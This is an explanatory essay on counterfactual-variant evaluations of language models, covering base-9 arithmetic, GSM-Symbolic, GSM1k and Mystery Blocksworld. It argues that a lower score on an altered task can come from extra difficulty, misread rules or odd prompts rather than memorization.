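# Why a lower score on counterfactual task variants need not show memorization

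## How a lower score on altered tasks came to be read as memorization

A counterfactual variant of a task is the same task under changed rules. Researchers give these variants to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model works out its answers or repeats them from its training text. One simple example is addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 45 + 27 is 72. The 5 and 7 make twelve, which is one ten and 2 left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and then 4, 2 and 1 make 7. In base 9, the left-hand column counts nines instead of tens. Twelve is one nine and 3 left over, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 73.

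Someone who understands carrying can add in both base 10 and base 9. A language model has seen far more addition in base 10, because nearly all written arithmetic uses it. Much lower accuracy in base 9 does not by itself show that the model memorized sums without ever grasping addition, though that is a natural inference. The drop, meaning accuracy on the usual or default task minus accuracy on the variant, can also occur in a model that has memorized nothing. The variant may take more work or require a skill that nobody meant to test. The model may have missed the changed rule, or the prompt may have been so odd that the model answered a different question.

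### Eleven tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues turned the idea into a general test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2024. Researchers usually test whether a model generalizes by asking it questions that weren't in its training data. But modern language models are trained on much of the web, which may well include the test questions and their answers. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore changed the rules of the tasks instead of relying on new questions.

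"Reasoning or Reciting?" defines a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under a "world" $w$, the set of conditions in which the task is done. If $x$ is "45 + 27", then $f_w(x)$ is 72 when $w$ is base 10 and 73 when $w$ is base 9. The default world is the set of conditions assumed in most written examples of the task. One part of the prompt states the task and the input, and another describes the world. The model's most probable output, $h(f, w, x)$, is correct if it equals $f_w(x)$. A model with a general method for $f$ should score about the same in the default world and an altered one, since only $w$ has changed. Altered worlds can be familiar ones. Base 9 is an old idea and surely appears in training text, though much less often than base 10.

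The eleven tasks varied widely. The models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They predicted the output of programs, and wrote programs, in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They identified the main subject and verb of English sentences with altered word order, and judged whether conclusions followed from premises that contradict common sense. They located objects in a room with the compass directions rearranged, and wrote code to draw things upside down or on their side. They gave fingerings for chords on a guitar or ukulele with retuned strings, and named a given note of a famous melody in an unusual key. In chess, they judged whether a four-move opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, and in the card game SET, they completed a set of three cards with one of the matching rules inverted.

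The tests covered four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (both March 2023 versions), Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Most tasks ran twice, first with a plain request and then with the phrase "Let's think step by step" added, which usually improves scores. With that phrase, GPT-4 scored as follows on four of the tasks.

| Task | Altered rule | Default score (%) | Altered score (%) | Drop (points) |
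|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 |
| Predicting program output | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 |

The drops are large, but GPT-4 kept more of its ability on some tasks than on others. The chess task is a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, so 53.6 percent is hardly better than guessing. A guesser would almost never get the right sum in base 9, so guessing can't explain GPT-4's 38.6 percent there. On the logic problems it kept most of its ability, though that comparison rests on only 81 items. The other models did far worse in base 9. GPT-3.5 scored 9.8 percent, and Claude and PaLM-2 both scored under 1 percent, although all three were good at base 10. Not every score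 fell. PaLM-2 placed objects correctly in 84 percent of rooms under the default compass and in 95 percent with north and south swapped.

These results are for models from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current systems. More recently, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic in bases 10 and 7 to eight open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. All eight solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, with numbers of up to ten digits. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40 percent of the problems stayed unsolved after all 32 attempts. The study was about repeated sampling and did not test for memorization, but one result shows how a low first-attempt score can mislead. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model was right on 8 percent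 of first attempts but solved 98 percent of the problems within 32 attempts. Blind guessing cannot explain that, because there are several hundred possible sums. The model had a method for base 7 that usually went wrong, though its first attempts alone would suggest it had none.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a drop to a verdict about the model has four premises.

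1. The variant calls for the same reasoning as the default task.
2. The variant is equally hard.
3. The model took in the changed rule.
4. The prompt was a fair request, one that a competent solver would read as the tester meant it.

Therefore the drop measures how far the model relies on the familiar version of the task.

The argument is sound if all four premises hold. Wu and colleagues anticipated most of the ways it could fail. They chose tasks in which, by their account, the general procedure stays the same and only the mapping from inputs to outputs changes. For the third premise, they added comprehension checks, which are simpler questions that a model can get right only if it has registered the new rule.

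They stated the second premise explicitly, as a condition on which their whole interpretation depends. If the task is "similarly hard" in both worlds, they wrote, then the difference in performance can be attributed to overfitting, meaning a fit so close to the default version that it does not carry over to others. They picked bases near 10 partly to keep the difficulty similar, and they conceded later in the paper that equal difficulty is not always attainable and may not even have an objective measure. But in the conclusion they attributed the gap to overfitting without repeating the condition, which is also missing from the abstract.

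The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to, as their own follow-up experiment on addition shows. They put worked examples before the question, each with the carrying spelled out. With sixteen examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent while base 10 stayed near 100, so a drop of about 60 points shrank to 11.5. They stressed, correctly, that the gap did not close and that the gains were levelling off. But a better prompt removed about four fifths of the drop with no change to the model's weights. Recall of base-10 sums cannot account for the recovery, because the test included only sums whose answers differ between the two bases. Either GPT-4 already had a workable method for base 9 that the bare instruction failed to bring out, or it could learn one from a few examples and apply it to new numbers, and one would expect neither from a system that only recites.

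The first premise can also fail in a way that makes the drop too small. Some altered tasks can be converted back to the default version. Suppose a logic problem about dogs is altered by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change the word back, recall or work out the familiar problem, and return the right answer. Wu and colleagues suspected that this may partly explain the high scores on altered logic problems. So neither a small drop nor a large one is enough to tell whether a model relied on memorization.

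### Two ways of depending on the familiar version

If all four premises hold, the model relies on the familiar version of the task, which it can do in more than one way.

Memorization here means producing an answer by recalling stored question-answer pairs or close copies of them. A model that has stored "45 + 27 = 72" and returns 72 when asked for the sum has memorized it. A condition-specific procedure computes the answer, but works only under the usual rules. One example is "If a column comes to ten or more, take away ten and carry one." This procedure solves every addition problem in base 10, including ones nobody has ever written down, so a child who uses it isn't reciting answers. It fails in base 9 because it always uses ten, where a more general method would use the base.

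A model asked to add 45 + 27 in base 9 could wrongly answer 72 for three reasons. It might have stored the base-10 sum, it might use a rule that always carries at ten, or it might be able to add in any base but have overlooked the words "base 9" in the prompt. The lower score doesn't show which explanation is right, and in this case neither does the wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on addition with longer numbers. As the numbers went from two digits to three and then four, its accuracy fell from 98.2 to 87.1 to 83.4 percent in base 10, and from 38.6 to 32.2 to 14.6 percent in base 9. They attributed the smaller decline in base 10 to memorization, reasoning that a stored answer is no harder to retrieve when the numbers are longer. Memorization is possible for two-digit sums, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs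 of four-digit numbers, and a model that gets 83 percent of a random sample right would need to have stored an implausible share of them. It seems more likely that GPT-4 has a reliable procedure for base 10 and a less reliable one for base 9, which would produce much the same pattern of scores.

Research on models' internals also supports this. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced which parts of several language models produce the answers to simple arithmetic problems. It found a sparse set of important neurons, each implementing a simple heuristic. One kind, for example, becomes active when a number in the problem falls within a certain range. Many such heuristics combined account for most of the models' accuracy. The paper concludes that models do arithmetic using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". This is one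 form a condition-specific procedure could take, and it shows that reasoning and reciting are not the only possibilities.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion is closer to this middle category than their title suggests. In the abstract, they refer to "narrow, non-transferable procedures for task-solving", which nearly defines a condition-specific procedure. They take the scores above chance as a sign of some general ability, and write that reasoning and reciting are not a dichotomy and can coexist on a continuum. They are not wholly consistent, since elsewhere in the paper they call memorization an overlooked confounding factor and describe some of their results as memorization-like. Still, the claim they defend at most length is about procedures that do not transfer.

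Press coverage blurred the distinction. MIT's own news article, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), attributed the models' performance on standard tasks to "overfitting to, or directly memorizing from" their training data, as if the difference mattered little. The Decoder's headline was *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, but the article said that the models were probably not just learning by rote and attributed the problem to "non-transferable behaviors" specific to standard conditions. heise online's headline, *AI models learn by heart and do not reason*, was the strongest, though its article also allowed that the models had some ability to generalize.

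### The strong inference in recent work

Researchers still read a lower score as evidence of memorization. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models that they had trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. They had another model rewrite some of the test problems so that each stated a false mathematical rule, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed that rule. The larger model scored 74.8 percent on the ordinary problems and 41.2 percent on the rewritten ones, while the smaller scored 64.2 and 36.0 percent. The researchers had said beforehand that a large drop would confirm their hypothesis that models recite instead of reasoning.

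To support this, they described a problem that changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Under this rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The model used the usual order anyway, and they called this "definitive evidence" that it recites knowledge. It is good evidence that the model did not apply the new rule on that problem. But the usual order is a procedure too, and a model that follows it is calculating. We also can't tell from one transcript how many of the other wrong answers came from following the usual rule and how many were ordinary mistakes on an unfamiliar task.

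Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students check 50 of their problems, and the students found about 93 percent unambiguous and 95 percent solvable. This supports the fourth premise but not the second, since a problem can be clear and solvable but much harder than the original. The rewritten problems also came from only a subset of the ordinary set, so the two scores do not cover the same problems before and after the change.

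The inference appears in its purest form in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026), which changed the wording of questions but not the rules. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, once as a paraphrase and once as an "indirect reference", which describes the people or things in the question without naming them. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. The caption to these results gives the rule for interpreting them: "A purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop."

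That is true only if the new versions are exactly as hard as the old ones, and the indirect versions are almost certainly harder. Suppose a question about the Treaty of Versailles becomes a question about the treaty that Germany signed in the Hall of Mirrors in 1919. The solver now has to identify the treaty before starting on the question, which adds a step and requires knowing where it was signed. A careful human with no memory of the exam could lose marks because of this change. The study has no human scores to show how many, though the paper recommends trying out questions on people first for a future benchmark.

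The paper's results are also hard to reconcile with the caption. GPT-4o scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, 67.7 percent against 58.8, and about the same on the indirect versions. By the zero-drop standard, it ought to be a pure reasoner, though it had also written the new versions, which may have helped it. Yet in another experiment in the same paper, which asked models to fill in a hidden answer option or a missing word, Reddy M and Karmakar counted 72.9 percent of the questions as showing signs of memorization by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, lost only 3.2 points on the indirect versions, but its starting score of 29.2 percent was barely above guessing and left little room to fall. They explained its small drop as memorization too, of a "distributed" kind that does not depend on exact wording. If a large drop means memorization and a small one can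 mean it as well, the size of the drop adds little evidence for that conclusion.

The paper's better argument is that scores dropped most where the questions were most widely available online, but the match is loose. Scores in law and ethics fell furthest, by 19.8 points each, with about seventeen questions per subject. Science and mathematics made up the most exposed category in the paper's web search, yet mathematics scores fell by only 5.1 points.

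Each of the four alternative explanations is a confound, a difference between the two versions of the task that could lower the score by itself. Each is a reason to doubt a particular premise.

| Confound | Premise it attacks | How it can cause a drop without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Missing side skill | 1. Same reasoning | The variant also requires counting positions in a long list, and the model miscounts |
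| Extra difficulty | 2. Equally hard | The variant takes more steps, and each step is another chance of error |
| Misunderstood rule | 3. The model took in the rule | The model adds correctly, but in base 10 |
| Odd prompt | 4. A fair request | The model treats the strange rule as a slip and answers the usual question |

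## When the altered task takes more work

A solver that makes occasional slips will score lower on a longer task, even one it understands perfectly. Suppose each step is correct with probability $r$, independently of the others, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. A solution with $k$ steps is then correct with probability $r^k$. At $r = 0.98$, a three-step solution succeeds 94 percent of the time and a ten-step solution 82 percent. The score falls by 12 percentage points because the task is longer, even if the solver has memorized nothing.

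This model is crude, since real steps differ in difficulty and a solver may notice and correct a mistake, but it gives a rough estimate of how much extra work a given drop would require. GPT-4 got 98.2 percent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. If base 9 only added steps, each as reliable as those in base 10, the base-9 method would need about 52 times as many steps as the base-10 method. No sensible way of adding two small numbers is that long, so the individual steps must also have been less reliable.

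A step can be unreliable because it is hard for anyone, like multiplying large numbers, or because the solver has had little practice with it. Only inherent difficulty is a confound. Errors from lack of practice reflect dependence on the familiar version of the task, which a test with altered rules is meant to detect.

### Two routes through a base-9 sum

How much work a base-9 sum takes depends on the solver's method. The direct method adds column by column, as in base 10, but carries at nine. The number of columns is the same, and carries are about equally common, with 44 percent of random digit pairs producing one in base 9 and 45 percent in base 10. The table of single-digit sums is slightly smaller, with 81 pairs instead of 100.

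The other method converts the numbers to base 10 and back. To add 45 and 27 in base 9, the solver works out that 45 is four nines and 5, or 41, and that 27 is two nines and 7, or 25. The sum is 66, which is seven nines and 3, so the answer is 73. This takes two multiplications, three additions and a division. If each of these six operations succeeds 98 percent of the time, all six succeed 89 percent of the time. In base 10, where the sum is a single operation, the same solver would be right 98 percent of the time. Longer numbers widen the gap, because each extra digit requires more multiplication to convert to base 10 and more division to convert back.

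In their limitations section, Wu and colleagues discussed unequal difficulty, noting that base 11 has one more digit to reason about than base 10 and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Both effects are small under the direct method. The sum of two random two-digit numbers has three digits 61 percent of the time in base 9 and 60 percent in base 10. All four models also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. Base 16 ought to be the hardest of the four, since it has 256 pairs of digits to add and uses letters for six of its digits. But it is common in computing, and programmers have written a great deal about it.

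GPT-4's scores on longer sums allow a rough estimate of how reliably it handled each column. In base 9, its accuracy on sums of two, three and four digits corresponds to success rates of 62, 69 and 62 percent per column. These rates are fairly steady, as one would expect from a column-by-column method that often makes mistakes. In base 10, the three-digit and four-digit scores both correspond to about 95.5 percent per column. At that rate GPT-4 should have got 91 percent of two-digit sums right, but it got 98.2 percent. Remembered sums could account for the surplus, which fits with Wu and colleagues, who suspect that memorization helped in base 10. But the surplus is only 7 points of the 60-point drop in two-digit accuracy from base 10 to base 9, and most of the rest would come from columns that fail more often in base 9. Three scores per base are weak evidence for these conclusions, and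 the way the model splits up long numbers could also affect the scores.

The conversion problem is more serious in their music task, which involved naming a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. The third note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is G in the key of C. To find it in the key of D, a solver could recall the G and move it up by the distance from C to D, which gives A. The first of these two steps is the whole original task. A solver could instead remember the tune as positions in a scale (first, first, fifth, fifth) and read off the fifth note of D major, which is also A. Wu and colleagues conceded that the two-step method is natural, that musicians often use it, and that a low score might therefore reflect a harder task.

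They replied that the model could use either method and that the prompt favors neither, so a model that takes the longer one may do so because it relies on the usual key. This is reasonable, but a drop that shows reliance on the usual key need not show that the model lacks a general method. A model that recalls the familiar version and transposes it correctly nine times in ten depends on the usual key, but it also has a method that works in every key. Before applying the reply to a particular model, we would have to know which method it used, and we can't tell that from the score.

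Extra work also lowered scores under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues made the card game SET harder by showing GPT-4 only one card of the set, or none, instead of two. They also split the melody results by how far into the tune the requested note came. In both cases, GPT-4's accuracy on the default and altered versions tended to rise and fall together. If a tester made only the altered version harder, accuracy on it would drop, and it would be a mistake to attribute that drop to the change of rule.

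### Later models in other bases

More recent models have done much better in unfamiliar bases, though not on quite the same test. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave four OpenAI models small puzzles about invented numerals in each base from 4 to 19 except 10. They ran each puzzle twice, once with the letters A to D as digits and once with made-up words, for 30 items in all. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one. GPT-4 missed the letter versions in bases 12 and 16, and the older GPT-3.5 solved 14 items.

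These results don't establish that the problem with bases had gone away by 2025, because the puzzles may not require much understanding of bases. The paper prints one of its templates, in which the solver sees three numerals with their ordinary values and must work out a fourth. A base-9 version might read: A B = 46, A C = 52, D B = 37, D C = ? The first two values differ by 6, and adding 6 to 37 gives the correct answer, 43. The same subtraction works in every base, so a solver could get full marks without identifying the base. The sample is also small, with one item per base and version. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the experiment to rule out the base as the reason models fail at harder puzzles about number words in real languages. It serves that purpose well enough, but it doesn't show how often the same models would add correctly in base 9.

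The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to that. They used 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. Since the lengths were the same in bases 7 and 10, a column-by-column method would take about the same number of steps in each. But the two results given earlier, for base-10 addition and base-7 multiplication, differ in operation as well as base, and multiplication takes much more work than addition. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit products. A solver who gets each product right 98 percent of the time would get all 100 right only 13 percent of the time, and could still make mistakes adding them up. With 99.9 percent accuracy on each product, the solver would get all 100 right 90 percent of the time.

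Repeated attempts also help to distinguish slips from recall. As noted earlier, the smallest model's score on three-digit additions in base 7 rose from 8 to 98 percent over 32 attempts. If the model had an 8 percent chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, it would solve about 93 percent of them within 32 attempts ($1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32}$), close to the actual figure. If it had instead stored the answers to 8 percent of the problems and had no method for the others, its score would have stayed near 8 percent however often it tried.

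### New numbers in old problems

None of the experiments discussed so far measured the extra difficulty directly, but other researchers later did so for one well-known result. GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems that developers have long used to test language models. Its questions are all over the web, so models may have trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The 5,000 new questions keep the usual rules of arithmetic, so they are not strictly counterfactual variants, but inferring memorization from a lower score on them has the same weaknesses.

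The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models, and most scored lower on the new questions than on the 100 originals. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0 to 82.1. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9, and o1-mini's rose. The researchers named leaked test questions as one possible explanation. They also hypothesized that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

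They then changed the names and the numbers separately. Scores stayed close to those on the original questions when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. Memorization could explain this pattern, since a stored answer is still correct when Sophie becomes Valeria but wrong when 31 becomes 71. A model that works out every answer would also show this pattern if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

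Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They examined the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues had printed in full. In the original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, and the solver must find the number of balls, which is 14. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original question, and nearly all the questions it does produce have larger numbers.

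To estimate how much larger numbers might lower accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues gave two of the models plain addition problems and measured how accuracy depended on the number of digits and carries. They then applied the step model to the toy problem, which takes three operations. For Phi-3.5-mini with the template's numbers, they estimated success rates of 94.9, 94.1 and 92.0 percent for the three operations, or 82.1 percent for the whole problem. With smaller numbers, closer to those in the original, the estimate was 86.6 percent. So larger numbers alone could lower the score on this problem by 4.5 points, which is similar in size to the model's 5.9-point drop across all the questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is better at arithmetic, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is one template out of 100, so it doesn't establish how much of any model's overall drop came from arithmetic.

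Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their questions had more three-digit answers than the originals, but argued that modern models handle numbers of that size almost perfectly. When they checked the equations that Gemma2-9B-it (a version trained to follow instructions) wrote in its solutions, 98.9 percent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new questions. At those rates, the chance of getting four equations in a row right is 95.7 percent on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the new questions, a drop of 2.3 points. That could account for part of the 7.9-point drop they reported for this model.

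Mirzadeh and colleagues' defense works better for another experiment, in which they made the questions longer. In one question, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first added clause introduces a third rate after 25 minutes, and the second adds a 25 percent discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.1 percent on the standard questions, 64.8 percent with one added clause and 44.8 percent with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, and took this as support for their view that models don't reason formally.

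Ivanova and colleagues replied that more clauses mean more operations, so accuracy should fall exponentially even if the model sets up every problem correctly. Both sides have a point. A clause can add several steps: the phone question takes four operations in its standard form, seven with the third rate, and nine plus a comparison with the discount. But if each step were equally reliable, a model would keep about the same share of its accuracy with each similar addition. Phi-3.5-mini kept 79 percent of its accuracy after the first clause and 69 percent after the second. Nor do calculation errors come close to explaining the scores on the longest questions. Gemma2-9B-it's equations there were 97.1 percent correct, which over nine equations would give 77 percent, and its reported score was 41.8. Something besides arithmetic was going wrong, perhaps in working out which calculations to do.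 It did not affect every model. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7 percent on the standard questions and 94.0 with two added clauses. (A further set of questions, with an irrelevant clause added, raises a different problem and comes up later under unnatural instructions.)

### How many of the drops were real

The other half of the critique was statistical. Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. A model that gets 88 of them right could have a true accuracy from about 80 to 93 percent, so a score of 82 on the new questions might not reflect a real change. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models and found that three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. "Significantly" here means that a difference that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the model were equally good at both sets. When they pooled one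 model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Ivanova and colleagues treated each answer as a weighted coin toss. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues granted that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that a solver who has truly understood a question should get every version of it right, particularly when only the names change. In terms of the step model, they expected genuine reasoning to have an $r$ of 1, or very nearly. They admitted that people make mistakes too, but believed that people make very few on school arithmetic, especially with paper to write on. They gave no human scores to support this. And if reasoning must be nearly perfect, any slip counts as evidence against it, so this standard can't help to separate carelessness from recall.

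Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Having the answers to individual questions, they could use a better method than either side had used before. The 50 versions of a question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that can solve one can often solve them all. For the largest model, Gemma-2-27B-it, 56 of the 100 templates came out either entirely right or entirely wrong. A generalized linear mixed model allows for this by giving each template its own baseline difficulty:

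$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + u_{\text{template}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. *Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and $u$ is higher for templates that are easier for the model. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_1$, measures how much the odds change between an original and a new version of the same question. To estimate its uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression up to 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates.

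Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. But 20 tests at the 5 percent level should produce about one false alarm, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, only the drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was still significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0 percent on the originals to 39.7 percent on the new versions.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the published scores that Ivanova and colleagues used. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists identical averages and spreads on the new questions for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and likewise for the two versions of Llama-3-8B. These look like copying errors. In the rerun, Gemma-7B scored about the same on both sets, compared with a 24-point loss in the table, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6 points, compared with a 13.6-point gain in the table. Two of the four significant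 results in the earlier critique depended on those entries.

To find out whether larger numbers were responsible, Długosz and colleagues needed a measure of how much calculation a question's numbers demand. They took the base-10 logarithm of each whole number written in digits and added these up:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

An extra digit on any number adds about 1 to this "digit load". The toy question with 31, 8, 9 and 62 has a load of 5.1, and one of its new versions, with 71, 47, 30 and 238, has a load of 7.4. Across the whole set, the new questions had modestly larger numbers than the originals, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. Długosz and colleagues then added $\gamma$ to the mixed model, so that it compared originals and new versions as if their numbers were equally large.

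The table shows the odds ratios for the eight models before and after this adjustment. An odds ratio of 0.50 means that the odds of a correct answer on a new version were half those on the original, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Model | Originals (%) | New versions (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
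| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues concluded correctly that number size accounts for the statistical significance of half the cases, but it explains only part of each of those four drops. Measured in log-odds, it explains roughly half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, about 40 percent for the Mistral model, and only about a fifth for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, where that was enough to make a borderline result significant. It explains essentially none of the effect for Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

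### What happened with other prompts

The original test gave each model eight solved problems before the question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote those solutions in four ways and tested the same eight models again. Two of the new formats were in ordinary language, one of them with separate headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. With the other two, the model had to write a short Python program, which a computer ran to get the answer, so the model still had to decide what to calculate but didn't have to do the calculation itself.

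For five of the eight models, the significant drop disappeared in all four formats. Phi-2's remained in both ordinary-language formats but disappeared in both program formats. With the simpler programs, Phi-2 solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the new versions. A model that had merely memorized the originals could not have solved two thirds of the new versions by writing programs for them. The adjustment for digit load had removed only about a fifth of Phi-2's drop, so the measure seems to miss much of what makes arithmetic hard for this model. It counts the digits in the question but leaves out fractions, carrying and the size of intermediate results. Arithmetic may not explain the whole drop, however, because Phi-2 often gave no answer at all in the original format, which it did not do in the others.

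Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drops of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral except the repetition of patterns learned in training. The scores don't clearly support this. Under the format with headings, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy on the new versions rose from 61.1 to 71.2 percent, while its accuracy on the originals rose only from 69.0 to 72.0. The questions hadn't changed, so any stored answers to the originals should have helped as much as before. The gap narrowed because the model got better at the new versions, much as GPT-4 did in base 9 after seeing worked examples. Długosz and colleagues do say that they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean that a model has improved on the new versions. Llama-3-8B's drop lost significance in the ordinary-language formats partly because its score on the originals fell from 55 percent to 21 and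 16, which left little room for a further fall.

The evidence supports much less than *GSM-Symbolic* claimed. Phi-2 has a large drop on new numbers that no statistical correction removes, but the drop disappears when a computer does its calculations. Three other models have drops that number size can't explain, but these depend on the prompt format and are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The general tendency is harder to dismiss. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Most of these drops were not significant individually, but with only 100 original questions, a real drop of 5 points would often go undetected. The 20 results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 originals and many are closely related. Still, small models of that period were probably somewhat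 worse at the new versions, partly because the numbers were larger. These results don't show that they could not reason. The rerun did not include any of the strongest models, and in the original data GPT-4o and o1-mini had no drop to explain.

### Matching the difficulty in advance

Researchers can try to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones, instead of correcting for difficulty afterwards. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. The writers aimed for the same spread in the number of solution steps as GSM8K, which removes the most obvious source of extra work.

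The researchers then checked the match on people who had not written the problems. In a fixed time, these people solved an average of about 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder for them and perhaps slightly easier. In a second check, they saw four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and had to pick out the new one. They succeeded about 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The first check matters more here, because two problems can look alike but differ in difficulty. It is fairly coarse, since each person solved only a handful of problems, but only a large error could hide a serious mismatch.

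Some models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Extra work does not explain these drops well, since people found the new problems no harder. The models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, as expected if they had seen those questions in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that the new problems were not available to other researchers. This kept the problems out of training data, but it also prevented anyone else from checking how well they matched GSM8K's. Even for the models that did worse, the GSM1k results are not evidence of recitation alone. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, none of which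 it could have seen.

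## Renaming the symbols while keeping the problem the same

The GSM1k team could only aim for problems as hard as the old ones and then check the match on human solvers. With planning problems, a tester can match one aspect of difficulty exactly, because changing only the names leaves the length of every solution the same.

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, and the solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The rules list the facts that must be true before each action and the facts that the action changes.

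Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words for the actions and facts. The table gives the rule for picking up block *a* in ordinary names, in misleading names from the widely used planning test set *PlanBench* (2022), and in random strings from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

| Names | Action | Facts it requires | New fact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pick up a | a is clear, a is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand is holding a |
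| Misleading | attack a | province a, planet a, harmony | pain a |
| Random | u64y1a9apusmslxb a | tv30k33pzoulq16w a, af9tse231jclsqad a, cq14o62p1yeke3ok | a46zhwykn6jvbabk a |

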